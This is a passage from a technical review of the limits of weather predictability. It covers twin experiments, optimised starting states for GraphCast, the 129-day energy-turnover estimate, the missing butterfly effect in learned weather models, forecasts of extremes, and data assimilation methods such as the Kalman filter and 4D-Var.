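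In *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather*, Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022) simulated smaller errors directly, cutting the starting uncertainty for 12 real weather situations in steps from 100% of its present level to 0.1%. Their global model was too coarse to simulate individual thunderstorms, so they added random terms to represent the errors that thunderstorms introduce. Cutting the uncertainty extended forecasts by four to five days in total, and nearly all of that gain came from the reduction to 10%. Below that level, the early growth of errors came mainly from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses in clouds. When the team removed the random terms, forecasts from the most accurate starting states lasted 5 to 10% longer. The levelling-off that Zhang and colleagues extrapolated therefore also appears in a different model with more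 starting dates, although it depends somewhat on how the model represents clouds.

That dependence is a good reason to use models that simulate rising moist air explicitly. Judt notes that global models with grid spacings above 10 kilometres generally cannot do so. Zhang and colleagues could run only one pair of 10-day simulations with a 3-kilometre model, in which errors grew much as they did in the ECMWF model. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) summarises longer experiments by Judt and by Selz, in which errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics. The intrinsic horizon may thus be longer for Singapore than for London. Part of the gap between 15 and 17 days in the middle latitudes may come from the choice of threshold, since the point where errors level off is the latest that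 anyone could reasonably choose.

All these figures depend on the model's errors growing as they do in the real atmosphere. Zhang and colleagues think that finer models will probably show more small-scale instabilities and faster error growth, in which case 15 days would be slightly optimistic. They also studied only two short periods, though they found similar limits in both hemispheres and both seasons.

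The horizon changes again for a narrower quantity, such as the position of a tropical cyclone. Zhou (2026), in *The Limit of Tropical Cyclone Track Predictabilities*, fitted a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially and then levels off, to past forecast errors. The largest error allowed was the one that five-day forecasts in the western North Pacific had reached by 2021. If forecasters could locate a storm's starting position to within 1 kilometre, their forecasts could stay within that tolerance for 13.7 days in the western North Pacific and 15.5 days in the Atlantic. At the present rate of progress, reaching those horizons would take 80 to 100 years. A stricter tolerance would shorten both horizons.

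### Fitting the starting state to later weather

Vonich and Hakim dispute the two-week limit using GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead, and feeding each prediction back into the model produces a longer forecast. It was trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. The study used a version with a grid spacing of one degree, about 110 kilometres at the equator, so its results concern only large weather patterns.

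The method searches for the starting state that would have produced the best forecast. It begins with the ERA5 state for a given date, runs GraphCast forward and compares the forecast with the weather that ERA5 records for the following days. Because GraphCast is a neural network, a computer can work backwards through it and calculate how a small change in each starting number would alter the total error L. It then shifts the whole starting state x in the direction that reduces the error:

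new x = x − η ∂L/∂x

where η sets the size of the step. The computer first does this 100 times for a two-day forecast, then extends the forecast by three days and repeats the process, and so on. Fitting a long forecast all at once is much harder, because the error then depends on the starting state in a very complicated way.

Vonich and Hakim fitted 732 starting states, two for every day of 2020, to the 14 days that followed. The mean squared error at day 10 fell by at least 77% in every case and by 86% on average, which corresponds to a reduction of about 63% in the typical size of the error. When they extended the fit to 32 days for 61 of the dates, the anomaly correlation at 500 hectopascals stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained statistically detectable until day 33.

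Nobody could have issued these forecasts in advance, because the method uses the weather it is supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that suitable starting states exist, and say that finding such states in real time is an open problem. They define the limit of predictability as the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error, whereas an identical-twin experiment measures how quickly two nearly identical states diverge. GraphCast itself is chaotic by the usual measure, since its errors doubled about once a day in a twin experiment.

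Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors limited forecasts to two weeks, no starting state should give a skilful forecast beyond that. But a chaotic model can sometimes match events that were unpredictable. For example, Lorenz's 1963 rule turns M into 2M below one half and into 2 − 2M above it. If a coin is tossed 20 times, with heads standing for a value below one half and tails for a value above, some interval of starting values about a millionth wide will make the rule reproduce all 20 tosses, whatever they were. Someone who has seen the tosses can work out that interval, but this doesn't mean the tosses could have been predicted.

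GraphCast is much less flexible than this, since it learned to produce realistic weather. Ten times as many rounds of adjustment brought no appreciable improvement, which suggests that it cannot match just anything. A 32-day fit also adjusts only about 1.6% as many numbers as it has to match. This is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because in the coin example a single number matches 20 tosses if it is precise enough, and each extra toss requires one more binary digit. Vonich and Hakim's longer fits similarly required finer and finer adjustments, so they had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic to go beyond 14 days.

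Some of the adjustments probably correct real errors in ERA5. They are about as large as the usual uncertainty in reconstructions of past weather. On average they strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. But adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the forecast error by only 1 to 2%. Nearly all the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date, which the method could find only by using later weather.

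Other adjustments compensate for GraphCast's faults. Vonich and Hakim gave the 732 starting states to Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model with a different design. Its error fell most at day 4, by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same lead time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two successive states that GraphCast starts from and has a finer grid. Even so, an improvement at day 4 cannot show that the conventional limit is wrong, because day 4 is well inside it.

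The forecasts fitted to 14 days are a fairer test because the weather after day 14 was not used to fit them. After that day, their errors grew at the ordinary rate, and their advantage over unadjusted forecasts disappeared near day 30. That is about 16 days after the last data used in the fit, close to the conventional limit. For the 32-day fits, the advantage ended around day 37, only five days after the last data.

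### The energy-turnover estimate

Wei Zhang, Zoltan Toth and colleagues (2026) proposed a limit of 129 days, plus or minus 7, in *A New Approach to Estimating the Limit of Predictability*. Toth objects that earlier studies had to make somewhat arbitrary assumptions about errors too small to observe or simulate. In the alternative described in Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?*, a closed, deterministic atmosphere would preserve all the information about its starting state forever, but the real atmosphere continually absorbs sunlight, whose photons have random phases. This noise spreads from the smallest scales to larger ones. On this argument, once incoming energy has replaced all the energy present at the start, no information about the starting state remains to base a prediction on.

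The turnover time is the atmosphere's energy divided by the rate at which energy passes through it. The air above one square metre of ground has a mass of about 10,000 kilograms and contains roughly 2.5 billion joules, mostly as heat. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. Dividing the energy by this rate gives a turnover time of about 10 million seconds, or 120 days.

Some reports give 71 days instead of 129, including iXBT Live's *Точный прогноз погоды на 71 день станет реальностью* ("Accurate 71-day weather forecasts will become a reality", 2026). Both numbers come from the same paper. It adds at most 57 days to the present 14 days of skilful forecasts, which makes 71. For a further 57 days, forecasts would retain some information but have less skill than people now consider useful, which brings the total to 129 days after rounding. Adrien (2026), in *La limite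 de prédiction météorologique serait de... 129 jours*, explains the distinction correctly, but Physics World quotes Toth as applying the 129-day figure to skilful forecasts.

The turnover time depends on which energy flows one counts. *Residence time of energy in Earth's atmosphere and in the Sun* (2019) gives about 56 days, which would correspond to a flow of roughly 520 watts per square metre, about what the atmosphere receives if one includes the heat and infrared radiation from the ground. The paper describes this as the time the atmosphere needs to recover from a global change in temperature, and draws no conclusion about forecasts. If new and old energy mix thoroughly, about 37% of the original energy remains after one turnover time.

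A more basic difficulty is that replacing a system's energy need not erase its history. The falling weight in a pendulum clock replaces the pendulum's energy many times a day, yet the timing of the swings still depends on when the clock was started, because the incoming energy disturbs the pendulum too little to destroy that information. Toth told Physics World that the team intuitively equated turnover time with the limit of predictability, but the clock shows that the two are not equivalent in every system.

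Weather forecasts already remain useful for about 10 days, longer than the atmosphere takes to replace the kinetic energy of its winds. That energy is about 1.5 million joules per square metre, and the atmosphere generates and dissipates it at about 2 to 2.5 watts per square metre, so it turns over in seven to nine days. Toth and colleagues could reasonably reply that the winds draw their energy from the atmosphere's heat, which still carries information about the starting state, but they would then be accepting that information can pass from old energy to new.

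Noise can also destroy information long before the energy has turned over. In the shell model of Bandak and colleagues, thermal noise made kilometre-wide eddies unpredictable after 17 minutes. The turnover time is therefore not a proven upper limit on how far ahead people will be able to forecast, nor an estimate of it.

### Where the estimates conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when each number is matched with its question.

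| Question | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How long are present forecasts skilful? | About 10 days | Zhang and colleagues |
| How long would they be skilful with a tenth of the starting error? | 13–15 days | Zhang and colleagues |
| When do nearly identical simulations become unrelated? | 17 days in the middle latitudes, over 20 in the tropics | Judt and Selz, in Vonich and Hakim |
| How long can GraphCast match past weather from a fitted starting state? | 27.5 days with a correlation of 0.6, detectably to day 33 | Vonich and Hakim |
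| How long does sunlight take to replace the atmosphere's energy? | 129 days | Toth and colleagues, in Physics World |

Longer-range forecasts are also consistent with the 15-day estimate, because the useful quantities at those ranges are probabilities and averages over a week or more, which can be predicted further ahead than the weather on a particular day. Vonich and Hakim cite ensemble forecasts with skill to about 23 days. They attribute this skill to averaging over random errors. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes an experimental ECMWF machine-learning model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

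Two disagreements remain. The first is about how far ahead skilful forecasts could eventually reach. Toth and colleagues believe the answer is 71 days, but the twin experiments put the limit for middle-latitude weather at about 15 to 17 days. Those experiments are compatible with a theoretical ceiling of 129 days, but not with 71 days of skill. The second is about how strongly small scales affect large ones. Zhang and colleagues found, as did Selz, Riemer and Craig, that errors from clouds and storms eventually limit how far ahead even the largest patterns can be predicted, whereas Vonich and Hakim suspect that these errors affect the large scales only weakly.

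The twin experiments provide the stronger evidence, because several models agree and none of them uses future weather. But the models could all share a fault, such as exaggerating how much errors in clouds affect large-scale weather. A decisive test would be to run forecasts from starting states improved using only observations available on the day. If those forecasts stayed skilful well beyond 15 days, the models behind the conventional limit would be wrong.

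## Why learned weather models forecast well without the smallest scales

GraphCast and Pangu-Weather contain no equations of fluid motion. Instead, a neural network N takes in the state of the whole atmosphere, x(t), and puts out the state a fixed time later:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

The step Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. Training compares the network's output with the ERA5 weather for the later time and adjusts the network's millions of parameters to reduce the average error over about 40 years of data. Longer forecasts repeat the step. The data don't show individual thunderclouds, only the larger patterns that the clouds helped to change. Such models now match or beat the best physics-based models on many standard measures.

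### Tiny errors that fail to grow

In a physics-based model, a tiny disturbance grows fastest in its first hours, mainly in thunderstorms. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found no such growth in the learned model Pangu-Weather. If the atmosphere behaved as Pangu-Weather does, better measurements could extend weather forecasts without limit.

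*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) repeated the test on six learned models. Each ensemble had five members, whose starting states differed by a thousandth of the present uncertainty in initial conditions. The paper compared them with ICON, a German physics-based model, run on a 2.5-kilometre grid, which is fine enough to simulate rising moist air. In ICON, the variance in wind between members grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where rain was falling. In Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, it grew from the start at the slow rate typical of large weather systems.

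Numerical noise caused the fast early growth in some of the other models. Learned models normally run on graphics processors, which round numbers coarsely, and the rounding errors were probably larger than the disturbances under study. On ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared in FourCastNet and in NeuralGCM, a hybrid that computes the large-scale flow from equations and learns the rest. GraphCast's spread fell about fivefold, and the remaining spread did not follow the rainfall.

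Selz and Craig also shrank the starting differences in steps and ran the ensembles for 45 days, using coarser grids for ICON to save computing time. ICON's useful forecast range levelled off at 12 to 13 days, measured with a stricter threshold than those behind the 15-day estimate. Pangu-Weather and Aurora kept gaining about the same amount of forecast time each time the starting differences were cut tenfold, as in ordinary chaos. None of the six models reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. This is another reason to doubt that GraphCast's month-long fits from optimised starting states show a longer predictability horizon in the real atmosphere.

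When starting errors are as large as in today's forecasts, ensembles from learned and physics-based models spread at similar rates. Selz and Craig have so far seen no sign that the missing effect harms routine forecasts.

### Predicting the past

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes both the missing growth and the models' surprising accuracy to coarse-grained training data. Part of the evidence comes from predicting the weather backwards. The researchers trained a network similar to Pangu-Weather on ERA5, then trained an identical network with each input and target swapped, so that it learned to predict the previous day's weather. The forecasts kept an anomaly correlation above 0.6 for 9.1 days, and the "backcasts" did so for 6.5 days.

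Backcasts should fail almost at once, because friction and mixing erase small differences, and running the equations backwards therefore magnifies every small error. In a metal bar, for example, a temperature ripple of wavenumber k fades in proportion to e^(−κk²t), where κ measures how quickly heat spreads. In reverse, the ripple grows as e^(κk²t). The finest ripples grow fastest, and even a rounding error in the sixteenth decimal place soon ruins the calculation.

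Lorenz's 1963 equations have the same problem. Nearby states on the attractor separate at a rate of 0.91 per unit of time, while states off the attractor approach it at a rate of 14.57. If time is reversed, states off the attractor move away from it at that faster rate, so errors grow 16 times faster than in a forecast and push the trajectory off the attractor.

The network avoids this problem by estimating which of the atmosphere's usual states most plausibly came a day earlier, instead of running the equations backwards. Those states all lie on or near the attractor. The training data also leave out the smallest scales, where dissipation is strongest. The remaining motion is closer to reversible, but not fully so, which would explain why backcasts fail sooner than forecasts. In the ERA5 models, the gap between the two was widest in the tropics, where storms make the atmosphere least reversible.

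### Training with and without the small scales

To test the effect of missing scales, Hassanzadeh and colleagues needed a system they could compute in full. They chose the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a toy atmosphere with eight slow variables X that form a ring, like weather around a circle of latitude. Each slow variable interacts with 32 fast variables Y, making 256 fast variables in all. With the standard settings, the equations are

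dX_i/dt = X_(i−1)(X_(i+1) − X_(i−2)) − X_i + 20 − Σ_j Y_(i,j)

dY_(i,j)/dt = −100 Y_(i,j+1)(Y_(i,j+2) − Y_(i,j−1)) − 10 Y_(i,j) + X_i

The products pass energy between neighbours, the terms −X_i and −10Y_(i,j) act as friction, and the number 20 is a steady driving force. The last term in each equation links the two scales. One unit of time corresponds to about five days of weather.

The team trained 12 networks of the same design with the same squared-error loss, six for forecasts and six for backcasts. Half received only the slow variables and half received all 264. Their time steps were equivalent to 36 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours. The two extremes behaved very differently:

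| | Slow variables only, 6-hour step | All variables, 36-minute step |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov time, measured in the slow variables | About 43 hours | About 4.5 hours |
| Growth of tiny disturbances | Same rate at every size | Faster for smaller disturbances |
| Forecast error in the slow variables | Small | About 7 times larger |
| Backcasts | Skilful for a time | Blow up |

The true system has a Lyapunov time of about 5.5 hours because the fast variables control how tiny errors grow, even in the slow variables. The network with all the variables has a similar Lyapunov time. The network with only the slow variables has learned the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones, but it contains no fast variables in which errors could multiply.

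The sevenfold difference in forecast error may have another cause. At each of the three time steps, the networks with all 264 variables made errors six to seven times larger in a single step than the networks with eight. Chaos has almost no time to amplify errors at the shortest step, so the difference there probably reflects the difficulty of predicting 264 numbers instead of eight. The Lyapunov times are good evidence that coarse-graining slows error growth, but they do not show how much of the sevenfold difference this slower growth explains.

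Pangu-Weather provides a test on real weather, because its developers trained separate networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one alone. Forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network and 2.0 days with the 1-hour network. In the 1-hour network, small disturbances grew much faster and spread from small scales to large ones, as the butterfly effect requires.

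Here too, ordinary inaccuracy may account for much of the loss. Each pass through a network adds error, and a two-day forecast takes 48 passes through the 1-hour network, while the 24-hour network covers nine days in nine passes. The 1-hour network also becomes unstable at high latitudes and generates small-scale variation that ERA5 barely contains. In Lorenz 96, shortening the time step changed little as long as the fast variables were missing, and ERA5 likewise lacks most of the small scales. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore call the growth only "butterfly-like".

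### Competing explanations for the missing growth

One alternative explanation is blurring. A network that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths away sharp features. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reply that their Lorenz 96 networks used squared error and still showed fast error growth when they had all the variables. This does not rule out blurring when the data are incomplete, because complete data determine the next state and so leave only one outcome to average.

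Diffusion models such as GenCast provide better evidence against blurring as the cause, because they draw sharp random samples but also lack the butterfly effect. In tests of these models, the researchers gave every ensemble member the same random numbers, so only the starting states differed. If the random numbers stand in for the missing small scales, holding them fixed may itself have kept the members from diverging.

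Selz and Craig put more weight on how the training data are made. Reanalyses come from data assimilation, which combines a model forecast with new observations to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. The errors in these estimates are about 1,000 times as large as the disturbances in the 2026 test, so a network cannot learn from reanalyses what such a disturbance would do. If its loss function rewards averages, the network should learn to give nearly the same forecast from nearly identical starting states.

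But the failure also occurs without assimilation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found it in networks trained on output from PlaSim, a simplified global climate model, and on the slow variables of Lorenz 96. In ERA5, assimilation errors and coarse-graining may both contribute. A finer reanalysis would restore some of the missing scales but would still contain large errors. A long, detailed simulation would avoid both problems, though Selz and Craig doubt that training on one is practical.

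In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four probabilistic models, which generate their own ensembles: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, ECMWF's AIFS-ENS and a probabilistic version of NeuralGCM. In all four, the peak of the ensemble's spread moved towards larger scales over five days, as in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. But the team concludes that the models struggle to reproduce rapid early growth at small scales.

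The evidence for that conclusion comes mainly from NeuralGCM. At wavelengths of about 400 kilometres, its ensemble began with less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's spread and did not catch up. The other three began near saturation at that scale, which left no room for rapid growth. GenCast and AIFS-ENS did handle energy unrealistically, because their small scales gained kinetic energy while those in the physics-based ensemble lost it. These results may not hold in other weather, since they all come from forecasts with one start date, 26 June 2021, which Selz and Craig had also used.

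### When more detail makes a forecast worse

Forecasting large weather patterns requires the combined effect of the small scales, but not the state of every eddy. Bottom-up simulation gets this effect by computing individual eddies. This works while the computed eddies resemble the real ones, but tiny errors can make a simulated cloud field unrecognisable within 6 to 12 hours. After that, the simulation uses the effect of the wrong eddies, and the error spreads to larger scales. A learned model uses an average effect instead, which is never exactly right on a given day but does not add this fast-growing error.

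More detail can therefore worsen a forecast of the large scales, but not when the equations and the starting state are both exact. The full Lorenz 96 equations, started from the true state, would outperform any of the networks. Finer grids usually improve physics-based weather models too, because they let the models compute directly some of the scales that they would otherwise represent with rough formulas. The gains shrink as grids become finer. Extra detail is most useful when the available approximation is poor and the detail can be measured.

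Leaving out rapid small-scale error growth probably gives today's weather forecasts only a modest direct benefit. Selz, Riemer and Craig found that this growth dominates only when starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are trying to explain why 40 years of data are enough to train learned models, and do not claim that the missing growth explains why these models beat physics-based ones. An earlier estimate was that forecasting from similar past weather would require 10³⁰ years of data. Slower error growth makes an exact match with past weather less important, and neural networks can also interpolate between past cases and apply what they learn in one region to another.

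### Unprecedented extremes

A rule learned from past weather may fail in weather unlike any in the training data. In 2026 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues recount in *Beyond the record* (2026) that the learned models underestimated both how often local records for heat, cold and wind would be broken and by how much.

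Even a perfect forecast of the average would show some of this error. Suppose tomorrow's maximum temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39. Among such days, if we look only at those that reached 42, the forecast is always three degrees too low. A single physics-based run predicts one possible outcome instead of the average, so it correctly forecasts more records but also forecasts more that never happen.

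*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted missed records and false alarms in forecasts for 2022. The physics-based model missed 47% of heat records, and 65% of the heat records it forecast did not occur. Aurora missed 73%, but only 29% of its record forecasts were false alarms. After the team accounted for differences in how often the models forecast records, the forecasts were roughly equally informative, though Pangu-Weather's were somewhat less so.

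Probabilistic models avoid the problem by forecasting a range of outcomes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of record temperatures exceeded every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 21% for the learned models. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based misses to 9 to 16%, so much of the gap came from correctable bias. The learned models still gave better probabilities overall. Against weather station measurements, the gap was smaller, with misses of 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble and 50 to 52% for the learned models.

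Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that learned ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble for heat and cold in 2022, with mixed results for wind. Their advantage for heat grew as the threshold rose further above the old record. But only 28 cases remained at the most extreme threshold, and the improvement in two-day forecasts came mainly from fewer false alarms. On the extremes that did occur, three of the four learned models scored worse than the physics-based ensemble.

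These studies make it unlikely that learned models generally fail when temperatures exceed local records. But a record temperature in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a network trained on global data has been trained on Madrid's weather too. Weather without precedent anywhere is a harder test, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite studies in which learned models failed to forecast such extremes. They suggest that the missing small scales may be partly responsible, but do not test this.

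### Responses to changed conditions

Leaving out small-scale detail may cause larger errors when the system itself changes. A network learns the average effect of the small scales under past conditions. In a warmer climate, the same large-scale pattern might occur with different clouds and storms, and the average it learned would be wrong.

Networks trained on coarse-grained output from detailed climate simulations can closely reproduce key statistics of those simulations, but they may still respond incorrectly to a change in forcing, the outside influences that drive a system. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite work by Fabrizio Falasca (2025) in which learned models that lacked some of a system's variables failed to reproduce its response to changed forcing. Those models were idealised, so the result is a warning for full climate models but does not establish that they fail in the same way.

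## Measuring the starting state

Even with a perfect model, the horizon T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀) depends on δ₀, the error in the starting state. Forecasters keep δ₀ small by repeating data assimilation with each new batch of observations. Learned models depend on assimilation too. ECMWF's AIFS went into daily operation in February 2025, and Dance (2025) points out that it needs the same kind of starting estimate as the physics-based model that runs beside it.

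### One assimilation cycle

Observations alone cannot supply the starting state because there are far fewer observations than variables to estimate. *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues) reports that ECMWF receives about 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control. *Fifty years of data assimilation at ECMWF* (ECMWF, 2025) puts the number of variables at around a billion. Each estimate uses about 12 hours of data, so there is roughly one observation for every 30 unknowns. According to the Met Office (2025), satellites supply 90 to 95% of the observations it assimilates, but balloons, aircraft and surface stations provide about 20% of the benefit to its forecasts.

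A forecast from the previous estimate fills the gaps. Suppose it puts the temperature at a weather station at 10 °C, with an error variance (average squared error) of 3, while the thermometer reads 14 °C with an error variance of 1. The system moves the forecast towards the reading by a fraction K of the difference:

K = forecast variance / (forecast variance + observation variance) = 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75

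The corrected temperature is 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 13 °C. Its error variance is (1 − 0.75) × 3 = 0.75, lower than the variance of either the forecast or the reading. The model then runs forward from the corrected state until the next observations arrive, and the cycle repeats.

Satellites measure radiation rather than temperature, so the system calculates the radiation the satellite would have measured if the forecast were right and compares that with the actual reading. One reading can also correct the forecast for places nobody observed. If the forecast has a storm too far west, a single ship's pressure reading can shift the forecast winds and rain around the storm as well.

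### The error that remains

If the model is perfect but errors double between readings, the variance of 0.75 in the example grows back to 3, because doubling an error multiplies its variance by 4. The next reading reduces it to 0.75 again, and repeating the cycle never lowers it further.

More generally, let the error grow by a factor a between readings, let R be the variance of each reading's error, and let P be the variance after a correction. Independent pieces of information combine by adding the inverses of their variances, so the variance after the next correction is given by

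1/P_next = 1/(a²P) + 1/R

In a steady cycle P_next equals P. If a is greater than 1, this gives

P = R(1 − 1/a²)

With a = 2, P is 0.75R. A better model cannot lower this floor, because the calculation already assumes a perfect one. Old readings help little because chaos magnifies their errors. A reading from one step ago counts a quarter as much as a new one, and a reading from two steps ago counts a sixteenth as much. All the readings together, including the newest, therefore count as much as 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 new readings.

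If a = 1, old readings remain as useful as new ones, and n readings reduce the error variance to R/n. If a is less than 1, the error shrinks toward zero even without readings. The floor therefore results from error growth and noisy observations together.

Better observations lower the floor. Halving R halves it to 0.375 of the original R, while observing twice as often reduces a from 2 to √2 and the floor to 0.5R. The ranking can reverse in a more realistic system. *Data assimilation for chaotic dynamics* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2020) found that more frequent observations of a simulated atmosphere reduced the error more than more precise ones did. This may be because errors left to grow for a long time stop behaving linearly, which makes the corrections less accurate. Frequent readings help less if they share an error, as when a thermometer always reads a degree too high.

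### Three ways to estimate the state

The Kalman filter extends the thermometer calculation to many variables. It takes in the previous estimate x and a table P of the variances and covariances of its errors, which records how an error in one variable goes with errors in the others. It also needs a matrix M that advances the state, a matrix H that converts a state into expected readings, and the covariances Q and R of the model and observation errors. The forecast step is

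x_f = Mx,  P_f = MPMᵀ + Q

and the correction, given the readings y, is

K = P_f Hᵀ(HP_f Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x_new = x_f + K(y − Hx_f),  P_new = (I − KH)P_f

where I is the identity matrix. The filter assumes that M and H are linear and that the errors are unbiased and Gaussian (following a bell curve), with known covariances. Under those assumptions no other method has a smaller expected squared error, so the floor in the one-variable example holds for every method. The atmosphere is not linear, however, and with a billion variables P would have 10¹⁸ entries.

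Four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var, looks for the starting state x₀ whose forecast best fits all the observations in a time window. ECMWF adopted it in 1997 with a 6-hour window and later extended the window to 12 hours. The method takes in the observations, the model and an earlier forecast x_b of the starting state, and minimises

J(x₀) = ½(x₀ − x_b)ᵀB⁻¹(x₀ − x_b) + ½ Σ_k [y_k − H_k(x_k)]ᵀR_k⁻¹[y_k − H_k(x_k)]

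Here x_k is the state that the model reaches at time k from x₀, and B is the error covariance of the earlier forecast. The first term penalises departures from that forecast, and the second penalises misfits to the observations. To find the minimum, the computer propagates the misfits backward through a linearised version of the model, which gives the change needed in x₀. Vonich and Hakim fitted GraphCast's starting states in a similar way, but 4D-Var uses only observations that are already available.

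The usual version of 4D-Var assumes that the model is perfect within the window, that errors are Gaussian and that nonlinearity is mild. A "weak-constraint" version allows for model error and estimates it too. At ECMWF, this version reduced persistent temperature errors in the stratosphere.

The ensemble Kalman filter replaces the enormous table P with an ensemble of model runs. It estimates the forecast's error covariances from the spread of the runs, then uses the observations to correct each run with the Kalman formula. The runs can follow the full nonlinear model, but the correction still treats errors as Gaussian. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 100 runs are enough in many applications.

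A small ensemble will show some correlations by chance, such as between pressure in Lisbon and wind in Tokyo. Forecasters therefore let each observation affect only the area around it, and they artificially widen the ensemble's spread. ECMWF combines the ensemble approach with 4D-Var by running an ensemble of 4D-Var calculations, which shows where the forecast is least certain that day.

### The directions that need observing

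An ensemble of 100 runs can represent errors in at most 99 independent directions, out of a billion. It can still work, partly because errors in most directions die out on their own.

A system has as many Lyapunov exponents as variables, and the λ in the horizon formula is the largest. Errors grow in directions with a positive exponent, persist in neutral directions with a zero exponent, and shrink in directions with a negative exponent. Anna Trevisan and her collaborators proposed correcting errors only in the growing and neutral directions, a method called assimilation in the unstable subspace.

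For linear systems with a perfect model, *Degenerate Kalman filter error covariances and their convergence onto the unstable subspace* (Bocquet, Gurumoorthy and colleagues, 2016) proves that the Kalman filter's error variance in a shrinking direction with exponent λᵢ falls at least about as fast as e^(2λᵢt). Eventually all the remaining error lies in the growing and neutral directions. If the observations cover those directions well enough and the initial ensemble represents them, the final uncertainty does not depend on the initial uncertainty.

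The number of such directions can be small, even in a large model. Carrassi and colleagues cite an atmospheric model with about 100,000 variables and only 24 growing or neutral directions. They also tested a 20-variable atmospheric model with four such directions. The error of an ensemble Kalman filter dropped sharply once the ensemble had five members, and adding more members did not reduce it further. Covering four directions takes five members because the spread around an average has one fewer independent direction than there are members. In an earlier experiment, adding one observation per cycle where the growing errors were largest improved the estimate far more than adding it at a fixed or random place.

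The figure of 24 is probably much too low for the real atmosphere. It comes from a model of large-scale flow that leaves out thunderstorms and small eddies, where errors grow fastest. A model that included them would have many more directions in which errors grow.

Observing only the directions in which errors grow is enough for a perfect model, but a real model also needs observations in some of the directions in which errors shrink. Carrassi and colleagues describe a 10-variable test that added random error with a variance of 1 in every direction at each step. In the direction where errors shrank most slowly, the uncorrected variance averaged about 808, because errors there sometimes grew for a while before shrinking. In the next direction, it averaged 28.

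Researchers disagree about whether observing the other directions can do harm. *Four-dimensional variational assimilation in the unstable subspace* (2009) reports that correcting every direction made 4D-Var worse, because noise in the observations sustained errors that would otherwise have died out. Carrassi and colleagues found no such harm with an ensemble Kalman filter or a particle filter, which weights many model runs by how well they match the observations. The difference may arise because a filter that updates its own uncertainty estimates assigns little uncertainty to the shrinking directions, so noisy observations there have little effect. Traditional 4D-Var uses fixed error statistics and can adjust the state to fit that noise.

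### Forecasting directly from observations

Some machine-learning systems predict future weather directly from recent measurements, without first making a separate estimate of the atmosphere's state. ECMWF calls its version AI-DOP, for direct observation prediction. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) presents it alongside the traditional sequence of observation, assimilation and forecast.

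*DAWP* (2025) argues against relying on reanalyses because they arrive late, use only some of the observations and depend on physics-based forecasting systems. But observations are scattered irregularly, while a forecast has to cover the whole globe. According to the paper, this mismatch made earlier systems that forecast directly from observations learn poorly. DAWP therefore restores an assimilation step, but applies it to satellite measurements instead of a physical model's variables.

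*Multimodal Spatiotemporal Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Latent Video Flow-matching* (2026) treats the weather as a video of 32 frames. The system receives observations from balloons, surface stations and ships for the first eight frames and generates the other 24. Dense surface data helped it predict temperature two metres above the ground better than GraphDOP, ECMWF's earlier direct system, at every lead time. However, it accepts only data from instruments that directly measure one of ERA5's variables, which rules out raw satellite radiation.

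Direct systems do not yet perform as well as conventional ones. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026), which develops regional forecasts from local observations, acknowledges a significant gap between end-to-end systems and operational physics-based forecasts. Direct systems might eventually get useful information from the hundreds of millions of daily observations that ECMWF does not use, though many of these are probably redundant or faulty. Noise in the observations would still limit their accuracy, because a network that produces no explicit estimate of the present state still has to infer it from the same readings.

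### Whether the starting state or the model is the limit

The one-variable example can include model error. Suppose the model adds a random error of variance Q at each step. With a = 2 and Q = R, the variance after each correction rises only from 0.75R to 0.81R, because new readings keep removing most of the model's error. A long forecast has no such corrections. After n steps its error variance is

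a²ⁿP + Q(a²ⁿ − 1)/(a² − 1)

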